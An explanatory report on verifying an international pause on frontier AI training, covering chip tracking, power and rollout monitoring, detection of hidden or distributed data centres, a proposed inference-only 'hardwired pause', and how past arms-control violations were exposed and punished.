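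Each government would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Beijing might doubt a statement signed by an American chip, and Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese one. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that concluded that no single technique can assure a buyer that a highly capable adversary hasn't altered a chip during design or manufacture.

Rerunning secret work requires a computer that neither side can use to steal from the other, so Shavit proposed a neutral cluster of chips. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, can show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but he considered them too slow for large training runs.

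Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar "mutually verified data center" in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Both governments would examine its hardware and software and help guard the building. The host would load its records, and the program would report only whether they matched the declared work. The data centre could be fairly small because it would rerun only samples of the work. Scher and Thiergart call a computer that both sides trust "a tall order". Each government would have to be confident that the other had hidden nothing in the equipment, and the records inside would be extremely valuable to steal.

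### When inference is part of training

A treaty that forbids large training runs but permits inference is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, which involves a great deal of both. Engineers call the model's attempts at a task rollouts, and generating them is inference.

Generating rollouts is the main bottleneck in this kind of training, according to *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on an AI model for science. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also reports that it takes most of the time. By the rule of thumb in the first section, generating a token takes 2 × N operations and learning from it takes 6 × N, so rollouts account for only about a quarter of the arithmetic if the model learns once from each token. They still take longer than the learning because a chip generating text one token at a time spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

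For much of such a run, then, power meter readings would probably look like those from serving customers. *Intern-S2-Preview* describes using the same chips for both stages and switching them back and forth. Other developers put the stages on separate groups of chips, so that one group does only inference. A treaty would have to specify whether that group is taking part in training, and whether its operations count towards the limit.

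Inspectors could still use some differences between inference and reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that customers' requests arrive unpredictably, while a trainer launches tasks in batches and often repeats them. A company also usually serves the same model for a long time, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing the weights. Inspectors could therefore require a site that claims to do only inference to use an approved, unchanging model, and could rerun some of its requests on their own copy to check that the answers match.

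This rule would not stop a developer from collecting an unchanging model's answers and later training another model on them, so inspectors would also need to cover the site where that training happens. Monitoring inference itself is at an earlier stage. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no company offers measurements of the energy used by individual requests, and rates this as a speculative way to govern AI.

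### Checking research into better methods

Researchers often need very few chips to find a better training method. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half required less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The draft agreement lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, so the limit would still allow much of this research. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

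A new method is also harder to define than a new chip. Inspectors can count chips without understanding what they do, but to judge research they have to understand it and guess what it might lead to. Some of the same research could make an existing model cheaper to run, which the parties to a treaty might want to allow.

Scher lists 28 possible measures against forbidden research. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most useful against secret projects. He takes inspiration from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to the whistleblower's family. At known AI companies, software could search code for forbidden methods and alert a human inspector only when it found something suspicious.

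The most promising measure is to have inspectors review the code for any training on the large clusters they inspect and reject methods that nobody had used before the agreement. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail at a larger scale, and researchers need many more chips to find out which ones still work. Most large clusters would be under inspection, so a secret team might still discover something but would struggle to use it unless it also had a large secret data centre.

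Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce research on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. But criminal law would not deter a government that ordered its own scientists to continue. Interviews and whistleblowers would also become less useful if AI systems did most of the research, because a secret project would then need few people who might talk. Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify limits on research.

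### How soon inspectors could do this

The three most detailed overviews of verification seem to disagree about how ready it is.

| Overview | What could work now | What needs more time |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections and chip counts | Most other methods need years of research, though one kind of secure processor might take less than two years to design and test |
| Baker and colleagues | Some assurance from interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | States could probably get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress |
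| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to share or pool resources, but not rules on what data centres compute | Rules on data centres, within about five years of serious effort |

Scher and Thiergart say that many agreements could probably be verified even if governments needed the agreements very soon, while Harack and colleagues say that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today. The difference comes largely from how much access each team expects inspectors to have. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and note that people inside a data centre can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that the rules might have to cover secret military work. So if the United States and China let each other's inspectors read code and question staff, they could start verifying an agreement much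 sooner than if they insisted on complete confidentiality.

Neither team gives a firm cost estimate. Experts consulted for the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* disagreed about verification built into hardware. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it totally impossible. That range is too wide for a government to plan around. Even if the optimistic estimate is right, the cost of equipping every large data centre is still unknown. In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring could determine how long a pause lasts.

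The agreement among the more hopeful studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a small group of people wrote many of them. For example, Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage both worked on the report by Harack and colleagues. Mauricio Baker and Gabriel Kulp wrote one of the three overviews together, and each also co-wrote one of the power experiments. The overview by Baker and colleagues was a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed.

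The 2026 tests are real progress. As recently as April, Ansari wrote that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. But the tests cover only one chip or a simulated building. A convincing trial would put a meter on a large working data centre, have a skilled team try to hide training there, and let outsiders judge the results. Until someone runs such a trial, a government that relied on these instruments without people on site would be taking a considerable risk.

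### What inspection would give away

A state might reject even inspections that worked perfectly. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general. A state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but that information may help a rival attack it. If no form of inspection can prove compliance without creating this risk, the states will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the rivalry between the great powers before the Second World War and in the Cold War.

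The problem could be severe for AI. Rivals could use a list of data centres to choose targets, and Katzke and Futerman expect that they might attack such sites in a race to superintelligence. A record of when the chips are busy could reveal preparations for a military operation. Inspecting a model also carries a risk that inspecting a missile doesn't, because anyone who copies the model's weights has the model.

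Much of the technology in this section is meant to reduce this conflict. Hashes let a host commit to its records without showing them, and a jointly trusted computer could examine the records and report only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also suggests tamper-evident power meters and network monitors, which would measure a chip's activity without access to the computation. But it warns that confidential computing on today's chips is probably not secure against every attack a state could carry out.

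Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War made more agreements possible, including the 1987 treaty that eliminated the superpowers' intermediate-range missiles. This is some reason to think that the conflict between transparency and security depends partly on the available tools. But the tools proposed for AI protect code and weights much better than they protect the location and size of a site, which inspectors would have to know to count the chips.

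Revealing locations may be tolerable for commercial data centres, because their locations are often public and satellites can photograph them anyway. Military sites are a harder problem. Exempting them would make them the obvious place to break an agreement, but generals would have good reasons to object to their inclusion. A government that wanted to protect such a site from foreign governments might also not declare it.

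## Finding undeclared data centres and chips

Inspectors can use power meters and reruns only at data centres they know about. A state could train a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre with untracked chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware in *How to Catch a GPU* and concluded that finding hidden capacity is the task most likely to become impossible as dangerous training requires fewer chips.

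Searchers can trace chips from the few factories that make them or look for the places where chips are running. How thorough the search must be depends on how many chips a forbidden training run would need.

### How many chips a secret run would need

At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would take about three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and four years to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest known runs of 2025. So a hidden building with this many chips could be a serious threat or almost useless, depending on how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model.

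Other proposals set the limit higher. In Koopmanschap and Barten's list, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid training above 10²⁵ FLOP, while Anthony Aguirre and a group led by Andrea Miotti would each forbid it above 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows roughly how many H100s it would take to reach each total in a year, and how much power they would draw at about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

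| Size of run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.08 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 0.8 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 40,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 80 MW |

Eighty H100s cost about $2.5 million in 2025 and would fit in a shipping container, whereas eighty thousand draw as much electricity as about 65,000 American homes. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is therefore much easier to police than the much lower one chosen by Scher and colleagues, but it would allow training runs twice as large as the largest known ones of 2025.

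### Following chips from the factory

The supply chain for advanced chips is unusually easy to watch. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that fast memory. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, and it depends on the German firm Zeiss for their mirrors. Shipping one of these machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to an article in Mint.

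A secret factory for such chips seems very unlikely. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD figures that making semiconductors can involve more than 1,000 steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. A factory also needs a steady supply of spare parts and visits from the equipment makers' engineers. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one covertly today. They also think that, in the worst case, governments could halt production because there are so few plants.

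Inspectors could register each new chip where it is made and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared site. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Inspectors would have to subtract the scrapped chips and the declared ones from the number ever made, then find out what happened to the rest.

The best public attempt to trace AI chips comes from Epoch AI, a research institute. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, it traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the others to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. But it traced only about three million chips, or 15 per cent of the total, to specific buildings.

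The other 85 per cent are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch set out to catalogue only the largest data centres. It used permits, company documents and satellite images, and could not demand sales records, whereas a treaty inspectorate could. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips and would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

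Even a very good census would leave room for cheating. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, and these were as fast as H100s, the missing chips could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks. To rule out such a run over a whole year, inspectors would have to account for all but 40,000 chips, or 0.2 per cent of the total, which is demanding but perhaps possible. They could miss only 80 if they wanted to rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody could hope to be that thorough with chips already sold.

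William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, is more hopeful. He told the magazine Nautilus that expensive equipment leaves a long paper trail, partly because a business that fails to report a $10 million purchase to the tax authorities loses a large deduction. Such records should work well for finding chips owned by ordinary companies, but a government hiding its own programme would have no taxes to save and would control the records.

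### Chips that have already gone missing

The US export controls introduced in October 2022 to keep advanced chips out of China are the closest thing to a test of chip accounting. They cover sales, but until recently almost nobody checked where the chips went afterwards.

*5G CATS* (2026), a paper on authenticating chips, describes two prosecutions. In August 2025 federal prosecutors charged two people from the Los Angeles area with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million worth of servers had gone to China by a similar route with false paperwork. These are allegations so far. In both cases investigators reconstructed the shipments from shipping and payment records,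 months or years after the chips had left.

The cases that reach court are probably a small part of the trade. By one press estimate, $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. At the price of an H100, that would be about 32,000 chips. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Inspectors would therefore have to start from records in which the error may be larger than the number of chips needed for a forbidden training run.

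Some of the servers in the Earthmade case held RTX 4090 and 5090 cards, which Nvidia sells mainly for computer games. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis, and a census limited to data-centre chips would miss them too. Gaming cards are less convenient than data-centre chips for training large models, but people are evidently willing to smuggle them.

Smuggling chips might be harder under a moratorium than it is now. Chinese buyers of restricted chips are evading an American rule that Beijing opposes, so Chinese officials have little reason to help find them. If China had signed a moratorium and meant to keep it, its customs service and police would also be looking for smugglers. If it signed without meaning to comply, foreign investigators would have to work without that help, and the American experience suggests they would be slow.

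Better tracking could shorten the delay. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check whether chips are still at their licensed location, who is using them and what for. These checks could start within about a year. The paper focuses on American export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think the same checks could help monitor an international agreement.

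The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can usually establish which country the chip is in. A chip that stops replying might be broken or stolen, and should be inspected in either case. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that chips should work only if they can confirm their location, because an owner could switch off a milder system. This would have to be designed into future chips, so it does little about the millions already in use.

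### What a hidden site looks like from outside

The other search starts with the buildings that house the chips. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is often visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how this changes with the size of the data centre.

| H100s at the site | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
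| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Similar to units on 43% of US commercial buildings |

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a classifier to find data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The claim that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones rests mainly on this result. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from a single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Four misses are too few to show exactly where detection fails.

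Finding a data centre is only the first step, because most data centres are legal. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a study estimating that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough that inspectors could plausibly check each one. The same study estimates that there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses also use about that much power.

Electricity records, like meters inside a known site, can help reveal AI training because chips that train day and night draw a steady load, while an office uses less power in the evening. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock. Cryptocurrency mines are another source of large loads. The US government has identified 137 of them, some of which draw up to 500 MW. A large steady load is therefore only a reason for inspectors to visit. Inspectors would depend on the grid operator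 to share its records, which an operator under orders from a cheating government would not do.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. A state that hid one could weaken most of these signs. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. They add that it is highly uncertain how much concealment could achieve. Concealment hardly matters for the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because sites far too small to need hiding would be enough to exceed it.

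### The people who would know

Secret projects also need people, and some of them may talk. Suppose a project employs 500 people, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of telling an outsider in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks is about 39 per cent. With 50 employees, it falls to 5 per cent. Real employees don't decide independently, because the same fear or loyalty may keep them all quiet, so the true chance could be much lower. Still, small sites need fewer people, which makes them less likely to be exposed this way.

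Researchers are harder to replace than technicians. Barnett notes that few people can meaningfully advance the most capable models, so others might notice if several of the best researchers stopped publishing or changed jobs without explanation. This sign would become less useful if AI systems took over much of the research.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate the chance of catching a well-hidden project, because they say there is too little public information to judge what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining everything they have. According to Gan, an agreement holds only while each country still has time to answer a secret advance, so cheating has to be caught in time. Three independent methods that each had a 15 per cent chance of doing this would together have a 39 per cent chance, so governments may not need any single method to be good. But nobody outside intelligence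 agencies can say whether 15 per cent is realistic, and a government that overestimates its own agencies would think it is safer than it is.

The chance of finding a secret project also has to be measured over the time the project needs to succeed. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes designing a pause around that time and takes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. That deal's limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. For AI, negotiators would have to estimate how long it takes to find a secret project, then set limits under which cheating would take longer. This is a sensible way to choose a limit, but the amount of computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

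### When less computing is enough

Researchers disagree about how fast the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability is falling. The estimates Barnett collects range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The low end is close to the finding of a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computing needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The estimates probably differ partly because researchers measure different things, since better data and later stages of training can make a model more useful without making it much better at predicting text.

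The next table shows how long the 10,000 hidden H100s would need to train a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The middle column uses an arbitrary intermediate rate.

| When the run starts | Requirement falls 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| In one year | 16 months | 5 months | 24 days |
| In two years | 5 months | 2 weeks | 10 hours |
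| In three years | 54 days | 35 hours | 10 minutes |

Even the slowest rate in the table is a problem for anyone searching for undeclared sites. Within three years, a site at the lower edge of what satellites can reliably find would need less than two months for a training run that now takes it four years. The last figure in the table isn't believable, and a sixtyfold rate surely can't continue for long.

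A patient cheat would wait for better training methods instead of starting the four-year run. If those methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, a team that waited 16 months and then trained for 11 would finish in 27 months. Searchers would have very little to find during the first 16 months.

These figures assume that progress continues during the moratorium and that it reaches the secret team. Both are less likely if the agreement restricts research, and a small team would then have to work out for itself much of what it now learns from others. The table better describes the period when governments are still negotiating.

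### Training spread over many sites

A state could also divide the chips among many small sites. Until recently this was impractical because the chips exchange so much data during training. A model with 100 billion weights requires them to exchange 200 gigabytes at each step. If a step takes ten seconds, that is 160 gigabits a second, far more than an ordinary internet connection can carry.

Newer methods let sites train separately and combine their corrections only occasionally. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, the sites do this about every 500 steps. The same 200 gigabytes can then be sent over 83 minutes, which takes about 320 megabits a second, and many offices have a connection that fast. Barnett notes that frontier companies and small groups are both still publishing improvements.

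This is a particular problem for the draft by Scher and colleagues, because it lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If distributed training worked with no loss of efficiency, five clusters of that size could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and 625 would match the site with 10,000 chips. In practice the sites would lose some time, and the method is much better established for small models than for the largest.

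Barnett mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as a possible remedy. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights takes 1.6 terabytes, and 16 H100s have about 1.3 terabytes. The limit of 16 chips therefore already makes it awkward to train a model of that size, although engineers have ways to save memory. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor many more owners. Internet providers could also watch for suspicious patterns of traffic, but a competent adversary might avoid producing them.

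Splitting a large training run across many small sites may hide it less well than it seems, because each extra site is another that searchers could find. If each of 100 sites had a 1 per cent chance of being found during the run, and the chances were independent, searchers would find at least one of them 63 per cent of the time. For a run that needed only five such sites, the figure would be about 5 per cent. Finding one site might not stop the run, but it would show that someone was cheating.

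### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", which would reduce the number of chips that inspectors have to track. Companies would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. The older chips would go out of service as the new ones became available. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, told Nautilus that such a pause might last ten years.

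A chip can be good at inference but bad at training because training repeatedly calculates corrections to a model's weights and stores the new ones, while inference leaves the weights unchanged. A manufacturer could restrict the operations that only training needs, or build a chip that runs only approved models.

In the most extreme version, the model is fixed in the silicon. *Hardwired*, an article about the Toronto start-up Taalas, describes a card that permanently holds Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by Meta. Taalas claims that the card produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, while drawing about 200 watts. Nobody had independently tested this when the article appeared. Llama 3.1 8B has only eight billion weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 such chips at the same density.

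Companies now have little reason to buy a chip that is tied to one model, because a better model soon comes out. Mint, which shares three authors with the proposal, points out that a pause would remove this drawback. Customers could keep using AI, perhaps more cheaply than before, which might weaken the demand to end the pause.

They argue first that it could last because a few governments could stop production of training chips by controlling the factories, the lithography machines and some of the materials. China has come closest to building a complete supply chain of its own, but Fithian says it still needs imported components and that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

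The other argument is that training a more advanced model would take too many chips to hide easily. By Fithian's account, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for perhaps four to six months. A cheat who wanted to get well beyond that model would need at least about that many chips for a long time, and would have to persuade everyone that they were being used for something else. Inspectors would have a much easier task than under Scher and colleagues' draft, because the aim here is to stop models better than today's, whereas the draft would also have forbidden many that already exist.

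The authors acknowledge in Mint that the pause might fail without a thorough enough census of existing chips, and that leaders in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience for it. The companies whose models are in use when the pause begins could become protected monopolists unless governments regulate them. Fithian adds that the tools for checking existing chips still need work. The plan also assumes that each country wants to pause if it can be sure that the other does.

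How long a pause could last depends mostly on training efficiency, and Mint makes the ten-year figure conditional on it. Suppose the compute needed for a given result kept falling threefold a year. After ten years it would have fallen by a factor of about 59,000, and 16 leftover H100s could match the result of a run that originally took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 15 days of training. Stopping the production of training chips could not sustain a ten-year pause under those conditions.

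But research would probably slow down. The top of Scher's speculative range for research under a legal ban is 10 per cent of its previous level. If research fell to that level and progress slowed in proportion, ten years would bring as much improvement as one year does now. The 10,000 hidden chips would then need 16 months on the low estimate of today's progress and 24 days on the high one. So a decade is plausible if research slows that much and the low estimate is roughly right, but controls on chips alone can't achieve it.

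The hardwired pause might help slow research, because researchers usually have to test new methods in large training runs, and fewer and fewer chips could do those. The plan would let researchers use some training chips for declared and open work in internationally governed "scientific preserves". But it would also leave the world with an enormous supply of chips for inference, and capable models can do research. Holliday answers that these models could not train their successors on inference-only chips. They could still look for better training methods, which a secret team could then use on older chips.

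A secret project could also use legal chips to generate large amounts of text from an approved model, then train a new model on that text elsewhere. But chips that run only approved models could not generate the new model's own attempts, which reinforcement learning normally requires. This is a good reason to prefer them to chips that merely train slowly. A state with skilled chip designers might also find ways around a restriction on a chip's operations, while weights fixed in silicon are much harder to change.

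### How much delay costs

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft agreement, and he worries that governments will wait until no such plan can work. He shares the hardwired pause proposal's view that new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold, and most of today's computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. But companies are selling more chips to more countries, and inspectors will have to find every training chip sold before a pause begins. Governments that expect a ban may also stockpile chips beforehand, so serious negotiations could make the census harder.

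Barnett sorts the possible obstacles by how easily governments could reverse them. A refusal to admit inspectors is reversible, because leaders can change their minds. Hardware that has spread widely is hard to collect. Progress in algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo. He points out that a model which took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Nobody knows how to prove that every copy of such a file has been deleted.

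This limits what any search for training sites can achieve. Once a dangerous model existed, searchers would have to look for clusters small enough to fit in an office, and the satellite and power evidence suggests they would miss most of them. The hardwired pause would still help somewhat, because chips that run only approved models could not run the dangerous one, but the older chips could run it for as long as they kept working.

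Barnett proposes that, in the meantime, governments trace existing chips, require location checks on new ones and discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing from large providers instead. These steps would cost much less than a moratorium, and the chip registers would also help the United States enforce its existing export controls. But the steps would strengthen the largest cloud companies and annoy countries that want their own hardware.

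Barnett admits that nobody can say when it will be too late. His warning is therefore hard to disprove, and his institute, which wants a halt, has an obvious interest in urgency. The arithmetic still supports his main point that delay makes secret training runs harder to detect. If efficiency triples each year, a two-year delay cuts the number of chips needed for a given run by a factor of nine, while the stock in which they could be hidden grows.

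## What has followed when violations were found

Governments have responded to breaches of arms-control treaties in ways ranging from private complaints to war, sometimes more than a decade after the first good evidence. The table shows how long it took to expose each of five violations and how long it took anyone to impose a serious penalty. The dates are approximate.

| Violation | Began | Exposed | First serious penalty |
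|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1989 | None |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Early 1980s | 1991 | 1991 |
| Iran's nuclear programme | Late 1990s | 2002 | 2006 |
| North Korea's false plutonium report | 1992 | 1992 | 2006 |
| Syria's chemical weapons | 2013 | 2014 | 2017 |

### Four violations and what came of them

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans making and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined, then secretly expanded its weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government suspected the plant was the source, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the cause remained in dispute for a decade.

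*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that it took defectors to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. The first was Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Leningrad institute, who fled to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private but imposed no sanctions. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and ordered it to end, but Russia never let foreign inspectors into its military biological laboratories.

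If each of the 30,000 employees had independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of talking in a given year, as in the earlier example, somebody would almost certainly have talked within a year, but the secret lasted 14 years. If an AI agreement relied on whistleblowers in a closed country, violations could also stay secret for years.

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong, while Iraqi engineers worked on uranium enrichment in undeclared buildings. The inspectors learned how far this work had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive searches. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.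 The inspectors were then able to dismantle the programme because a military coalition had just defeated Iraq. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had, so enforcement can also go wrong when there is no violation.

The IAEA detected North Korea's violation quickly. In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's samples showed that it had done so several times. When inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years, but collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret uranium programme. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed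 sanctions only after the test.

In a post about countries that might stay outside an AI agreement, MIRI, the institute behind the draft moratorium, cites these "crippling sanctions" as an example of what the world can do. The sanctions have made North Korea poorer and may have discouraged other countries from copying it, but they have not made it give up its weapons.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. The threat led Syria to surrender about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces attacked with chlorine in 2014 and with sarin in 2017. A joint panel of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found the government responsible, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian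 air base in 2017, and joined Britain and France in striking other targets with missiles in 2018. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but opponents in the Security Council blocked tougher measures, according to Wasil (2024) in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*.

### Iran before and after the 2015 deal

An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, but the agency has no power to punish anyone, so it reported the matter to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions in 2006. In 2015, Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear program and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions.

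President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. The next day the head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, said that Iran was keeping its commitments, according to UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018). The UN Secretary-General counted 11 such findings by the agency since January 2016. Its inspectors had found no more than the permitted 5,060 centrifuges at the Natanz plant and no uranium enriched beyond the 3.67 per cent limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report Confirms Iran’s Compliance with the JCPOA*, but they asked Iran to grant some access more promptly.

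The Trump administration objected mainly that the Iran nuclear deal was too shallow, since it did not cover the country's missiles or its part in regional conflicts. Critics also doubted that inspectors would find a hidden programme. Wasil and his colleagues recount that Iran kept to the deal for a while, then complied less as American sanctions tightened. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

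Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and hit them again in a war that began on 28 February 2026. The attacks seem to have stopped work there. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants. But inspectors have been unable to enter them for more than 16 months and don't know what has become of the enriched uranium, which could be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out access until the war had ended for good, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He suspected that the agency wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked.

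An attack on a data centre could have a similar result. It would destroy chips and probably end inspections, but copies of the model's weights, which are far easier to hide than uranium, might survive elsewhere.

The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. This gives Beijing another reason, besides the American exits from the Paris Agreement, to doubt American promises.

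### Limits that held

Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in about three years. START I, their first treaty to reduce long-range weapons, allowed each country to keep inspectors at some of the other's sites around the clock. According to Wasil and his colleagues, these inspectors could check every vehicle and container large enough to hold a banned item. Both countries made the required cuts.

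Some violations of these treaties ended well too. In 1983 an American satellite found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty on missile defences forbade one. Without using force, the United States complained for years and made the radar an obstacle to further agreements. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to tear the radar down. But when the United States concluded in 2014 that Russia had tested a missile banned by the 1987 treaty, five years of complaints achieved nothing, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

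Inspections under New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, ended before its limits did. Russia stopped admitting inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, blaming Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments nevertheless said they would keep to the numerical limits until the treaty's term ended in 2026. They could tolerate some uncertainty because each had more than a thousand deployed warheads, and a few hidden ones would not have enabled either side to disarm the other. A state that feared losing an AI race would have less reason to tolerate uncertainty about its rival's compliance.

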